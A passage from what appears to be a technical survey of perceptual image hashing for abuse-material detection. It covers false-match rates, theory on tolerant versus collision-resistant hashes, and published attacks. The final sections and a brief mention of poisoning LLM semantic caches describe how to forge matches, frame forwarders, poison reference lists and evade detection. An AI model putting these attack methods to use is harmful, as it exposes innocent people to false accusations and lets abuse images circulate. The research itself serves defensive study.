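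The figure of 50 billion later appeared in descriptions of the product. In *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* (2019), his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Farid gave PhotoDNA an "expected error rate" of about one in 50 billion without explaining how he had arrived at it. Two years later, in an interview with Fairbrother for *Safeguarding Podcast* (2021), he again said that PhotoDNA distinguishes images to about one in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023), which puts the rate at "no more than 1 in 50 billion, based on testing". They trace this figure to Farid's testimony and know of no rigorous independent evaluation that confirms it.

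What the rate refers to is also unclear. If it means one false match per 50 billion comparisons, it corresponds to an effective length of 35.5 bits, and the portrait study's result at a threshold of 150 hardly contradicts it. The study found one false match in about 20 billion pairs, and a hash with exactly the claimed rate would have had a one in three chance of producing at least one. At a threshold of 175, however, the observed rate was about 80 times the claimed one.

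The wording of the 2008 requirement suggests a rate per *image*, which is much harder to meet because a service compares each image with the whole list. NCMEC's list has about 80,000 images, according to Fairbrother's interview. If the listed images were portraits like those in the study and the threshold were 150, about one harmless portrait in 250,000 would match something on the list, which is some 200,000 times the claimed rate. The rate per image also rises as the list grows, even if the hash stays the same.

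Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that the true rate is many orders of magnitude above the claimed one in 50 billion. But they compare the claimed rate with the share of images in a collection that collide with any other image in it. That share is neither a rate per comparison nor a rate per image checked against a list. Their evidence clearly refutes the claim only if the claimed rate counts images rather than comparisons.

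The best public evidence in PhotoDNA's favour comes from its early use. Microsoft's *500 million friends against child exploitation* reports that by May 2011 the company had checked more than two billion images, found about 2,500 matches and had no false positives. Two billion images without an error suggest that the false-positive rate per image is probably below about one in 700 million, but they can't establish a rate of one in 50 billion. The result is much stronger evidence about the rate per comparison. The lists held 4,000 or 10,000 signatures, so Microsoft made at least eight trillion comparisons. At the rate found for portraits with a threshold of 150, that many comparisons would have produced about 400 false matches.

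Microsoft's early threshold may have been stricter than 150, or its users' pictures may have resembled the listed images much less than the portraits resemble each other. Either way, PhotoDNA's error rate depends on the threshold and the kind of image.

### False matches in use

The rates that companies publish today usually use a different denominator, the number of items flagged. Meta restored about 1,800 of the 1.5 million items it had acted against among EU users in 2024. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite the resulting 0.12 per cent as Meta's false positive rate after appeals and consider it in line with their estimates for PhotoDNA. But the similarity means little, because their estimates are shares of all images, while Meta's figure is a share of only the images it acted against. Meta's figure also leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed. In its 2023 report, the European Commission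 noted that such reversal rates do not necessarily match the statistical definition of a false positive.

Google's figure is more informative because it comes from human review of flagged items. Reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that Google's hash matching flagged in 2024, or 0.54 per cent. For Amazon's 2025 scan of AI training data, the rejection rate was 99.60 per cent.

Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) brought the scan to public attention in January, before Amazon disclosed how many of its matches were wrong. Child safety officials complained that the company had not told them where the material came from. According to MediaPost, other large technology companies that scanned their training data had together made only "a handful of reports" and gave more detail about the source. Amazon said it had deliberately set a loose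 threshold, and in April it confirmed the number of false positives in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley.

Amazon scanned billions of items and wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand. Still, nearly all its matches were false, with about 250 false matches for every confirmed abuse image. Neither the letter nor Amazon's transparency report identifies the hash or gives the threshold, so outsiders can't tell how many false matches a stricter threshold would have prevented.

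The false matches also distorted public debate. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* describes how news outlets mistook a sharp rise in AI-related reports to NCMEC for a surge in AI-generated abuse images. Most of the reports came from companies checking training data against lists of known images. According to The Star, Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. In its letter to Grassley, Amazon said it had since added filters that "substantially reduce the false positive rate", but it did not give the new rate.

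## The argument that tolerance must allow adversarial collisions

At the rate measured for NeuralHash and portraits, someone who tried pictures at random would need about 1.7 billion comparisons to get one false match. An attacker who could steer towards a match would need far fewer. According to a common argument, tolerance always makes such steering possible. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

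1. A matcher that compresses items into short codes gives some different items the same code.
2. A tolerant matcher gives nearby items nearby codes.
3. If codes change gradually, an attacker can tell whether a change has brought a false match closer.
4. An attacker can therefore find adversarial collisions.

*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to semantic caches, treating their embeddings as fuzzy hashes. Similar prompts tend to get similar codes, a property the paper calls locality. Its opposite is the avalanche effect, in which a small change to the input scrambles the whole output. In the strict version, flipping any one input bit flips each output bit with a probability of one half. About 128 bits of a 256-bit digest then change, as many as would differ between the digests of two unrelated files. Zhang and colleagues argue that collision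 resistance needs avalanche, that a useful cache needs locality, and that semantic caches are therefore inherently vulnerable.

Other papers describe the conflict more cautiously. *Chronology of Multi-Agent Interactions for Provenance of Evolving Information* (2025) calls it a "fundamental dilemma", but concludes only that perceptual hashes lack strong guarantees of uniqueness. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) lists robustness to small edits and collision resistance as properties to expect of the same hash.

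### Existence is not findability

Compression does guarantee collisions. In their lecture notes, Bellare and Rogaway count them for SHA-1, an older cryptographic hash with 160-bit digests. There are 2²⁵⁶ messages of 256 bits, so on average 2⁹⁶ share each digest. But when Bellare and Rogaway wrote the notes, nobody had found two messages with the same digest.

Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, concludes that collision resistance is a statement about what people know. For every compressing hash, there is a short program that prints a collision, because the program only has to contain the colliding pair, but it may be that nobody knows which pair to write into it. This is true of both secure and insecure hashes, so compression alone can't explain why tolerant hashes would be easier to attack.

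In a similarity matcher, a collision is a false match only if the two items are genuinely different. For images, counting still proves that such collisions exist. PDQ has 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, or about 10⁷⁷. A picture can show a legible 100-digit number, and there are 10¹⁰⁰ such numbers, so pictures of different numbers must sometimes share a code. The counting argument is weaker for embeddings of short prompts. Twenty words take up roughly 100 bytes, while an embedding of 1,024 four-byte numbers takes up 4,096, so every prompt of that length could in principle have its own embedding. False matches between such prompts come from the threshold, which accepts embeddings that are close but not identical.

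### Locality without collisions, resistance without avalanche

The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, preserves every distance exactly and has no collisions. It is a poor hash because it doesn't compress anything, so a company that used it would have to keep the abuse images themselves on its reference list. Any conflict must therefore come from locality and compression together, not from locality alone. Zhang and colleagues do not prove that this combination is always insecure, and cryptographers have built compressing functions that are provably both local and secure for one kind of distance.

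Collision resistance doesn't require avalanche either. Take a secure hash *H* and append the first *k* bits of the input to its output:

$$H'(x) = H(x)\,\|\,x_1x_2\ldots x_k$$

Any collision in *H′* is also a collision in *H*, so the longer hash is at least as secure as the original. But it lacks avalanche, because changing any later bit of the input leaves the last *k* bits of the output unchanged. Rogaway's formal definition doesn't require avalanche either, since it scores an attacking algorithm only by its chance of producing two different inputs with equal hashes. Avalanche also doesn't guarantee collision resistance. SHA-1 scrambles its output thoroughly, but researchers published a collision in 2017.

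The appended bits do not produce a secure *similarity* matcher, however. Suppose that *H* gives 256 bits and the designer appends the first 2,304 bits of the input, for a 2,560-bit code. Changing one later bit of a file alters about 128 bits of the code, or 5 per cent, while two random files differ in about half. A threshold of 10 per cent would tolerate the change, but it would also match any two files that begin with the same 2,304 bits, even if the rest differs. Finding two files with close codes is therefore trivial, although finding two with equal codes is still infeasible. A matcher with a threshold has to make both infeasible, which is a stricter requirement than a cryptographic hash has to meet.

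### What gradual change tells an attacker

The argument depends mostly on its premise about feedback. A lock with ten dials of ten digits has ten billion combinations, but if each dial clicks at its correct digit, a thief needs at most 100 tries. A code that changes gradually can help an attacker in a similar way. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) explains that a neural network's gradients, the rates at which its output responds to each part of the input, can guide a search for collisions. If a hash has no usable gradients, attackers can approximate them. Researchers have used this method to produce collisions with chosen images for PhotoDNA and PDQ.

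How much feedback an attacker gets depends on access. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested evasion against eight image hashes based on neural networks. Attacks succeeded 98.6 per cent of the time with white-box access and 20.6 per cent with black-box access, even though the black-box attacker could still see how far apart the codes were. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) found PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash notably robust to black-box evasion under realistic limits on queries and visible distortion. Adversarial collisions should generally be harder still, because the attacker has to reach a listed code, while an evader can move away from one in any direction.

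A code can tolerate some changes to a text without changing gradually. For example, a program can convert a text to lower case, strip the punctuation and then apply a cryptographic hash. Changes to capitals or punctuation, which the designer considers harmless, leave the code unchanged (locality), while any other change scrambles it (avalanche). An attacker never learns that a text is nearly a match, and would have to break the hash to find two texts with different words and the same code.

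Tolerance alone therefore doesn't imply that a matcher must allow adversarial collisions. That conclusion is plausible for matchers whose codes give an attacker useful feedback all the way from an innocent item to a listed one. Semantic caches seem to be among them, since Zhang and colleagues' attacks on caches mostly succeeded.

### A bound on ordinary false matches

Zhang and colleagues also offer a formal result, their Lemma 3.1, as a bound on the risk that comes with locality. Consider one stored answer. Let *g* be the share of queries for which that answer would be correct, and *h* the share that the cache matches to it. Then

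$$\Pr(\text{false}\mid\text{match}) \ge 1-\frac{g}{h}$$

Suppose the stored answer suits a fraction *g* of queries, but the cache returns it for a larger fraction *h*. Correct matches make up at most *g* of all queries, so false matches make up at least *h* − *g* of queries, or (*h* − *g*)/*h* of matches. If the answer suits 2 per cent of queries but the cache returns it for 5 per cent, at least three in five matches are wrong.

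The proof does not depend on embeddings, distances or tolerance, so the lemma holds equally for a cache that decides at random. The lemma is a fair warning against loose thresholds like the one Amazon used to scan its training data.

The lemma does not cover crafted matches, because *g* and *h* are shares of the queries that normally arrive. It also gives no useful bound when *h* is no larger than *g*. If the answer suits 2 per cent of queries and the cache returns it for 1 per cent, the formula gives a lower bound of −1 on the probability of a false match, which every probability satisfies. Exact matching meets this condition, but a cache that an attacker could fool at will can meet it too. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, no query matched a planted entry until the researchers crafted the entry to attract it, so the lemma could not have been used to predict the attack.

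### A chain of small changes

Lower-casing is safe because no series of changes to capitals can turn one text into a text with different words. But a chain of tiny changes connects any two pictures, so a matcher that requires equal codes must have borders where a tiny change alters the code. For two greyscale pictures of the same size, with 256 levels of brightness, the chain needs at most 255 steps, each changing no pixel by more than one level, which is too little for a person to see. A matcher that uses a threshold still has a border. If the chain starts at a listed picture and ends at one that does not match it, an invisible change at some step turns a match into a non-match.

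A person would judge the pictures on either side of that step the same way, so the matcher is wrong about one of them unless the case is borderline for people too. Either it has failed to match a recognisable copy of the listed picture, which is a successful evasion, or it has matched a picture that is not a recognisable copy, which is a false match.

The argument proves that no matcher can tolerate every small change to every picture, so in practice some evasion is possible. It doesn't show that adversarial collisions are easy to produce. The pictures on a direct path between two photographs are blends in which the listed photograph gradually fades, so a false match among them would probably still contain visible traces of it. Someone who wants to incriminate a stranger needs a picture that looks entirely innocent, and the argument gives no estimate of how hard that is to find.

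### Ignoring what matters

Some neural networks give the same output for inputs that a person would put in different classes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed this for image classifiers in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built a network that let them see what its decisions ignored, and used white-box access to it to change one handwritten digit into another step by step while the outputs stayed exactly the same. They also made sets of pictures with quite different contents, and a network trained on photographs gave every picture in a set the same probabilities for all 1,000 of its classes. That network was about as accurate as standard ones, and a similar attack on a standard network gave nearly the same result.

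Jacobsen and colleagues call this excessive invariance and trace it largely to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to choose the right class, even if it ignores the rest. In one test, they added a single pixel to each training digit, whose position gave away the answer. The network made no errors on these digits. When the researchers removed the pixel, it got 57 per cent wrong, because it had learned to rely on the pixel and neglect the digit's shape. A different training objective reduced the error to 35 per cent, so training causes at least part of the excessive invariance.

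Excessive invariance and excessive sensitivity are opposite errors:

| | A person sees the same thing | A person sees something different |
|---|---|---|
| The decision stays the same | Correct | Excessive invariance; in a matcher, a false match |
| The decision changes | Excessive sensitivity; in a matcher, a missed match | Correct |

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that making a model less sensitive to harmless changes can make it ignore changes that matter. Defences against adversarial inputs usually aim to keep a decision stable under every change up to some size *ε*. For a picture *x*, let *ε*\*(*x*) be the size of the smallest change that would make people label it differently. If *ε* is larger than *ε*\*(*x*), the stable region contains a picture that people label differently from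 *x*, so a model that labels *x* correctly must mislabel that picture. If *ε* is smaller, the model may still react to harmless changes larger than *ε*.

Tramèr and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier with a mathematical proof that, for 87 per cent of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could make it give a wrong label. They altered 100 digits automatically within this limit and asked people to label the results. The model kept the original label for 96 per cent of the altered digits, but its labels matched people's for only 63 per cent. For 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand, its labels matched people's for 12 per cent. The proof was correct, but it assumed that changes within the limit never alter what a digit is.

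Ordinary networks did better on such digits. In another test, the researchers altered a few pixels in each digit. When this changed people's answer, an undefended network agreed with the new answer 80 per cent of the time, while the three models most robust to such changes agreed 27 to 47 per cent of the time.

This is the best support for the claim that tolerance brings adversarial false matches, because here they are certain to exist and easy to find. The proof guarantees that no change within the limit will alter the model's decision, so the attacker needs no feedback from the model and only has to find a change that matters to people. The researcher who worked by hand managed this for 88 per cent of the digits. But these false matches lie close to the original item, so they are more like the propaganda picture with a mocking caption than a holiday photograph that matches an abuse image.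 The digits are also tiny, simple pictures, which Tramèr and colleagues chose because nobody could yet make models of more complex pictures stable under such large changes.

### What the trade-off assumes about distance

The trade-off arises when the chosen distance ranks changes differently from how people would. Suppose someone brightens a greyscale photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels by 10 levels. The Euclidean distance from the original is √(1,000,000 × 10²), or 10,000. If someone instead replaces a face that takes up 50 by 50 pixels, changing each pixel by 100 levels, the distance is √(2,500 × 100²), or 5,000. By this measure, the harmless change is twice as large as the one that puts a different person in the picture. A matcher that accepts every change up to 10,000, and so allows the brightening, must also accept the new face.

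Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every item is closer to everything that shares its label than to anything that doesn't. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the labelling task perfectly, because anyone who had one could label a new picture by finding the nearest labelled example. We can't expect to have such a distance for photographs. Definitions of collisions can run into the same difficulty. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* treats two images as different in meaning if their Euclidean distance is large, so a brightened copy that matches its original could count as a collision.

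The trade-off also assumes that the matcher must tolerate *every* change within the distance, but a designer can choose which transformations it tolerates. For example, a matcher that subtracts each picture's average brightness before comparing them will ignore the brightening (unless some pixels reach the maximum level) and can still detect the new face.

The trade-off may not appear if the permitted changes are small enough, even when a guarantee covers every change. In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image hash to resist both evasion and collisions, which they describe as conflicting aims. For changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel, they certified that 100 per cent of test images were safe from evasion and 95 per cent from collisions. The collision certificate compares only images in the test set, so it does not rule out a collision with a crafted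 image from outside the set.

Sun and colleagues tested two versions of CertPHash on 2,000 pairs of unrelated images. One version matched every pair, and the other matched about 6 per cent. A matcher that accepts everything never misses a copy, so a certificate against evasion means little unless the rate of false matches is reported with it. The choice of threshold may explain part of this poor result, because Sun and colleagues used the same one for all eight hashes they tested.

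Sun and colleagues' own defence takes a majority vote over many slightly noisy comparisons and alters reference images before publication. It gave all eight hashes a certificate against evasion. For the six that were not versions of CertPHash, at most 0.3 per cent of unrelated pairs matched. But the certified distance was only about 0.3, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 786,432 values in one of their images, a change of that size shifts each value by less than a tenth of a brightness level. That is far too small to alter what a picture shows, so the trade-off described by Tramèr and colleagues does not apply at that distance. Sun and colleagues did not test crafted collisions.

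For some purposes, a distance is aligned by definition. If an engineer wants to recognise a stored file after a faulty connection has flipped up to ten of its bits, "the same file" means any file within a Hamming distance of ten. No file within that distance counts as different, so the matcher can tolerate all such changes without making mistakes.

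## Hashes that tolerate small changes and still resist adversarial collisions

The engineer with the faulty connection needs a hash that is shorter than the file but still shows whether two files differ in at most ten bits. Cryptographers have built such hashes for Hamming distance, which is the number of differing bits. False matches exist because the hash is shorter than the file, but finding one is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. A hash that tolerates small changes therefore doesn't necessarily let an attacker find false matches.

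### What the hash has to guarantee

A property-preserving hash compresses inputs so that a program can check a chosen relation between two of them, such as whether their distance is below *t*, from the hashes alone. In *Adversarially Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions*, Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan (2019) asked when such a hash stays reliable if an attacker chooses the inputs. In one of their examples, face recognition, older methods guaranteed that a system would still recognise someone whose appearance had changed a little, but did not protect against a person altering her face slightly to pass for someone else.

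Such a hash has three algorithms. Sample picks a hash function *h* at random from a large family, Hash computes the code *h(x)* of an input, and Eval takes two codes and answers whether the relation *P* holds. In the strongest version, direct-access robustness, the attacker *A* receives the full description of *h* and then chooses two inputs. Every attacker with a feasible amount of computing time must fail almost always:

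$$\Pr\big[\,h \leftarrow \mathrm{Sample};\ (x,y) \leftarrow A(h)\ :\ \mathrm{Eval}(h(x),h(y)) \neq P(x,y)\,\big] \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

The security parameter λ works like the length of a key, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/λᶜ for every *c*. A wrong answer can be a false match or a missed one, so the definition rules out both adversarial collisions and evasion, even when the adversary has white-box access. If *P* is equality, the definition is the same as collision resistance.

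Boyle and colleagues also define weaker versions, in which the attacker has less access. If the attacker sees only yes-or-no answers and the relation has a definite answer for every pair, a hash that is reliable on inputs fixed in advance is secure. Nearly all the answers will be correct, so the attacker could have worked them out without the hash.

### Exact matching on many small pieces

Boyle and colleagues built a robust hash for a gap version of Hamming distance. The hash must correctly classify pairs of inputs that are clearly close or clearly far apart, but may give either answer for pairs in between. It works by applying exact matching to many overlapping pieces of the input.

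Suppose a file has a million bits. The designer fixes 2,000 sets of 2,000 bit positions each, so that every position belongs to four sets. An ordinary cryptographic hash turns the bits in each set into a 256-bit digest, which gives a code of 512,000 bits, about half the length of the file. Flipping ten bits changes at most 40 digests. If the designer spreads the sets well, flipping any hundred bits or more changes the contents of more than 40 sets. The matcher can therefore accept two files when at most 40 of their digests differ.

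An attacker who wanted a false match between files at least a hundred bits apart would need a set in which the bits differ but the digests agree, which would be a collision in the ordinary hash. The gap between 10 and 100 in this example is wide, but Boyle and colleagues prove that the gap can be any fixed proportion of the threshold, however small, if the threshold is small enough compared with the length of the input.

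This code changes gradually, and an attacker can watch the number of differing digests fall. That number falls only because the files are becoming more alike, so an attacker who uses it as a guide ends up with a genuine match.

### An exact threshold

*Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions for Hamming Distance and More* (Fleischhacker and Simkin, 2021) removed the gap with a hash that distinguishes distances below *t* from distances of *t* or more. The hash's length is proportional to *t*λ. However, its security depends on a new, little-studied assumption, and computing it takes several slow operations for every bit of input. *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions* (Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin, 2021) replaced the new assumption with a well-studied one about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

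Their construction starts by turning each string of bits into a set of numbers:

$$X=\{\,2i-x_i \;:\; i=1,\dots,n\,\}$$

A bit string can be encoded as a set of numbers, where position *i* contributes 2*i* − 1 if its bit is 1 and 2*i* if its bit is 0. For example, 1011 becomes {1, 4, 5, 7} and 1001 becomes {1, 4, 6, 7}. The one differing bit puts 5 in the first set and 6 in the second. Each differing bit adds two numbers that appear in only one of the sets, so a Hamming distance below *t* means there are fewer than 2*t* such numbers.

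The program then summarises the set in a table. Every possible number has a fingerprint, which is a column of integers modulo some *q*, taken from a random matrix *A*. For each row of the table, a random function assigns every number to a cell, and the program adds the fingerprint of each number in the set to its assigned cell. The completed table is the hash, and its size depends on *t* and the desired level of security, but very little on the length of the input.

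To compare two strings, the program subtracts one table from the other. The fingerprints of shared numbers cancel, so in the example 1, 4 and 7 disappear, leaving the fingerprint of 5 and the negative of the fingerprint of 6. In any row where 5 and 6 belong to different cells, one cell contains the fingerprint of 5 alone. The program recognises this fingerprint, records the number 5 and removes its fingerprint from every row. It then does the same with 6, which empties the table. Two recorded numbers mean a Hamming distance of one. If the strings differ in more places, the program repeats this step, which computer scientists call peeling. If it gets stuck, or records 2*t* numbers or more, it reports that the strings are far apart.

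Peeling could get stuck on two close strings if every remaining cell contained several fingerprints. Fleischhacker and colleagues prove that, with overwhelming probability over the choice of the assigning functions, no such pair exists, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power could not find one.

False matches do exist, and here the lattice problem comes in. For two distant strings to match, the program must empty the table after recording too few numbers. It must therefore have mistaken a sum of fingerprints for a single one, or overlooked fingerprints that cancelled each other. Suppose that the fingerprints of 3 and 8, minus that of 12, happen to add up to the fingerprint of 5. Then

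$$A_3+A_8-A_{12}-A_5 = 0 \pmod q$$

The Short Integer Solution problem is to find small whole-number coefficients, not all zero, that make the columns of a random matrix add up to zero. In the proof, anyone who fools the decoder can read off a solution in which every coefficient is between −2 and 2. Fingerprints long enough to eliminate such solutions would make the hash too long to compress anything.

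The problem is a good foundation because its random instances are provably about as hard as the hardest instances of another problem, finding a set of short independent vectors in a lattice. Every algorithm that Fleischhacker and colleagues knew of for the relevant approximate version of that lattice problem takes time exponential in the dimension.

### The lattice results of November 2026

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems. According to Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), it solves Ring-LWE and Module-LWE in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time, but its constants are apparently large enough to make it impractical even on a scalable quantum computer. Those problems use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes cryptography more efficient. Fleischhacker and colleagues' hash uses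 a uniformly random matrix, which has no such structure.

Some members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) saw Anthropic's results in advance. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems with unstructured lattices, and no better conventional attack on mainstream systems with either structured or unstructured lattices. Other findings in the same collection strengthen the theoretical basis for unstructured lattices. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also concludes that the new algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

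Secure tolerance doesn't depend on lattices. Holmgren, Liu and colleagues constructed a robust hash for exact Hamming distance from any collision-resistant hash in *Nearly Optimal Property Preserving Hashing*. Boyle and colleagues had already proved a converse, that for essentially every non-trivial relation, a direct-access robust hash can exist only if collision-resistant hashes exist. Tolerating a limited number of flipped bits therefore requires no stronger assumption than exact matching does.

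### How short the hash can be

Fleischhacker and colleagues' hash has a length of about λ²*t* bits, apart from logarithmic factors, and they prove that no such hash can be much shorter than *t* bits. Holmgren and colleagues give a more precise bound for *n*-bit inputs:

$$m \ge \log_2\binom{n}{t}$$

Suppose we have the hash of an unknown string *x* and a second string *y* whose distance from *x* is exactly the match threshold, *t*. Flipping one bit of *y* moves it either closer to *x*, which produces a match, or further away, which doesn't. Testing all *n* positions this way reveals *x*, so the hash must contain enough information to identify which *t* of the *n* positions differ.

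For a one-megabyte file and ten flipped bits, the bound on hash length is 208 bits. With λ = 128, Fleischhacker and colleagues' formula gives about 20 kilobytes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Holmgren and colleagues' shortest design needs fewer than 1,000 bits if its collision-resistant part takes 256 bits.

The first part of that design comes from an error-correcting code and lets a program list every candidate for the difference between two strings that has at most *t* non-zero positions. The second is a collision-resistant hash for which the hash of *x* − *y* can be computed from the hashes of *x* and *y*. The program accepts the pair only if a candidate has that hash. The true difference is on the list exactly when the strings differ in at most *t* positions, so if they are further apart, any candidate that passed the test would be a collision.

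| Robust hash | Distance it decides | Assumption | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyle and colleagues | Hamming, with a gap | Any collision-resistant hash | A chosen fraction of the input |
| Fleischhacker and Simkin | Exact Hamming | A new assumption about bilinear groups | *t*λ |
| Fleischhacker and colleagues | Exact Hamming | Short Integer Solution | λ²*t* |
| Holmgren and colleagues, shortest design | Exact Hamming | Discrete logarithm or Short Integer Solution | *t* log *n*, plus one digest |
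| Holmgren and colleagues, general design | Exact Hamming | Any collision-resistant hash | *t* log(*n*/*t*) digests |

Boyle and colleagues prove that a hash that reveals which of two numbers is larger must be at least as long as the numbers, because a binary search using its answers would recover them. The same limit applies to a hash that tests whether the exact Hamming distance between two inputs exceeds half their length.

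All these designs decide whether two inputs match by comparing codes that may differ. Holmgren and colleagues point out that a tolerant hash can't be robust if a match means equal codes, as in Apple's public summary of NeuralHash. Known lower bounds rule out a negligible error rate for such hashes even without an attacker.

### From bits to brightness

Hamming distance counts how many brightness values differ, however large or small the differences are. The L1 distance suits pictures better because it adds up how much each value has changed. In *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates*, Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar (2025) built a hash for a one-sided version, which adds up increases and decreases separately and requires each total to stay within its own limit. If four pixels change from (2, 1, 0, 4) to (3, 0, 1, 4), the increases total 2 and the decreases total 1.

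The hash represents a picture as a polynomial with one factor for each unit of brightness in each pixel, and keeps only the *t* + 1 lowest-degree coefficients. Dividing one picture's polynomial by another's cancels the factors they share, much as subtracting tables cancels shared numbers.

Asghar and colleagues prove that the hash never misses a pair within the limits, so changes that small cannot evade it. They have no such proof for false matches. Using a heuristic argument supported by simulations, they estimate that the probability of a false match is below 2⁻⁵¹ for 224-by-224-pixel colour images that nobody has crafted to collide. But they acknowledge that someone who knows the hash may be able to find a colliding pair. They also leave robust hashes for exact L1 distance and for Euclidean distance as an open problem. Boyle and colleagues cite an earlier result by Hardt and Woodruff that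 no *linear* hash can be robust for a gap version of Euclidean distance, even against an attacker who sees only the answers.

A matcher can tolerate small changes without giving similar items similar codes. When Asghar and colleagues changed one pixel of a small picture by one level, about 2,004 of the code's 2,007 coefficients changed on average, as many as differ between unrelated pictures. Eval can still detect that the two pictures are close.

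The same experiments show that the hash's distance fits human vision poorly. Among 9,459 photographs, the distance rule produced no false matches up to *t* = 325,000. Reducing a photograph's brightness by a quarter produced an average distance more than five times that limit, although the change was very small by a standard measure of perceived similarity. A threshold of two million would allow such a change, but up to 2 per cent of pairs of photographs would then match. A harmless upload checked against only 1,000 pictures could then produce as many as 20 false matches on average.

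Hash size and comparison time are further obstacles. By Asghar and colleagues' formula, a hash with *t* = 325,000 would be more than four times as long as the picture. With a slightly higher threshold and the picture divided into 1,000 blocks, comparing two hashes took about 13 seconds in total, although the blocks can be compared in parallel.

### Why this does not repair image matchers

A robust hash guarantees a correct answer about the distance between two inputs, but Hamming distance is a poor measure of how similar two pictures look, much as Euclidean distance is. If no colour value in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels is already at its maximum, raising every value by one level is invisible but flips at least 150,528 bits, one for each value. Putting a different face in a patch of 40 by 40 pixels changes at most 38,400 bits. By Holmgren and colleagues' bound, a hash that tolerated the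 invisible change would need to be about 650,000 bits long, more than half the length of the picture, and it would still match the picture with the new face to the original.

Resizing is worse because it changes the number of pixels, and the Hamming distance between pictures of different sizes isn't defined. Even if a program first scales both copies to the same size, most of their pixel values will still differ slightly.

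Holmgren and colleagues mention a common workaround, which is to describe each object by a list of features, one bit for each, and apply the robust hash to the list. The difficulty then lies in choosing the features. PDQ already describes a picture in 256 bits, and a program can compute the exact Hamming distance between two PDQ codes by comparing them directly. With a threshold of 30, a property-preserving hash of the code would need at least about 130 bits, and adding a 256-bit collision-resistant digest would make the hash longer than the code itself. The hash also wouldn't prevent false matches, because these arise earlier, when two different pictures receive close codes.

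Some pairs of celebrity portraits have identical NeuralHash codes. Applying a second hash to those codes would still give each pair identical results, however secure the second hash is. An attacker who can craft a picture with a listed code would therefore succeed just as well with the second hash in place.

To use the guarantee for pictures, a designer would need a robust hash for the relation "these two look the same to a person". That raises the same difficulty as the aligned distance described by Tramèr and colleagues, because the hash would have to detect visual similarity correctly, even on pictures an attacker chose. Holmgren and colleagues describe NeuralHash as essentially a failed attempt at such a hash.

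## Adversarial collisions and evasion in image hashes

Researchers have crafted false matches for NeuralHash, PhotoDNA and PDQ, and have altered pictures so that each hash fails to match them. Published success rates range from zero to 100 per cent, depending mostly on the researchers' goal, how much they knew about the hash, and how much visible damage to the picture they allowed.

### What an attacker might want

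The easiest collision to find is between any two different images, because the attacker can choose both. With an ideal 96-bit hash, an attacker should find one after hashing about 2⁴⁸ images. Matching a given code, such as one on a reference list, is much harder and takes about 2⁹⁶ attempts, or 8 × 10²⁸, with the same hash. Cryptographers call this a second preimage. If the list has a million codes, matching any one of them takes a millionth as many attempts.

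A threshold makes both tasks easier because the attacker needs only a near match. Suppose PDQ were an ideal 256-bit hash. At the suggested threshold of 30, a random picture would have about a 2⁻¹²⁶ chance of matching a given hash value. At a threshold of 90, it would match about once in 850,000 tries, so an attacker could find a match by searching a large photo collection.

Evasion is usually the easiest goal because the attacker can move the image's hash in any direction away from the listed one. A stricter threshold, which requires two hashes to be closer to count as a match, makes evasion easier and forging a match harder.

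Evasion harms the people in the pictures by letting images of their abuse keep circulating, while a forged match harms whoever ends up with the forged image. In *Squint Hard Enough*, Prokos, Fendley and colleagues describe an attacker who posts an innocent-looking image that matches a listed hash. Anyone who forwards it appears to have sent abuse material, and an attacker who can see the alerts also learns who forwarded it. According to the paper, providers often ban the accounts they report, even if the police later decide that the match was false.

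In another of their scenarios, the attacker alters an abuse image until its hash matches that of a legitimate picture, such as one from a political campaign, and gets the altered image added to the reference list. The service then flags everyone who shares the campaign picture, even if they never received a crafted image. Any two images with matching hashes pose the same danger if one of them gets onto a list. *Perceptual hashing technology*, an overview by the British communications regulator Ofcom, lists the need to trust the integrity of these databases among the method's inherent limitations.

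### Attacks with full knowledge of the hash

Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020), in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, tested nine 256-bit hashes with white-box access. Three were hand-designed and six used neural networks. For each hash, they tried to alter one photograph in each pair until its code exactly matched the other's. They succeeded for 94 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the hash. Chance can't explain this result, because unaltered photographs almost never shared a code.

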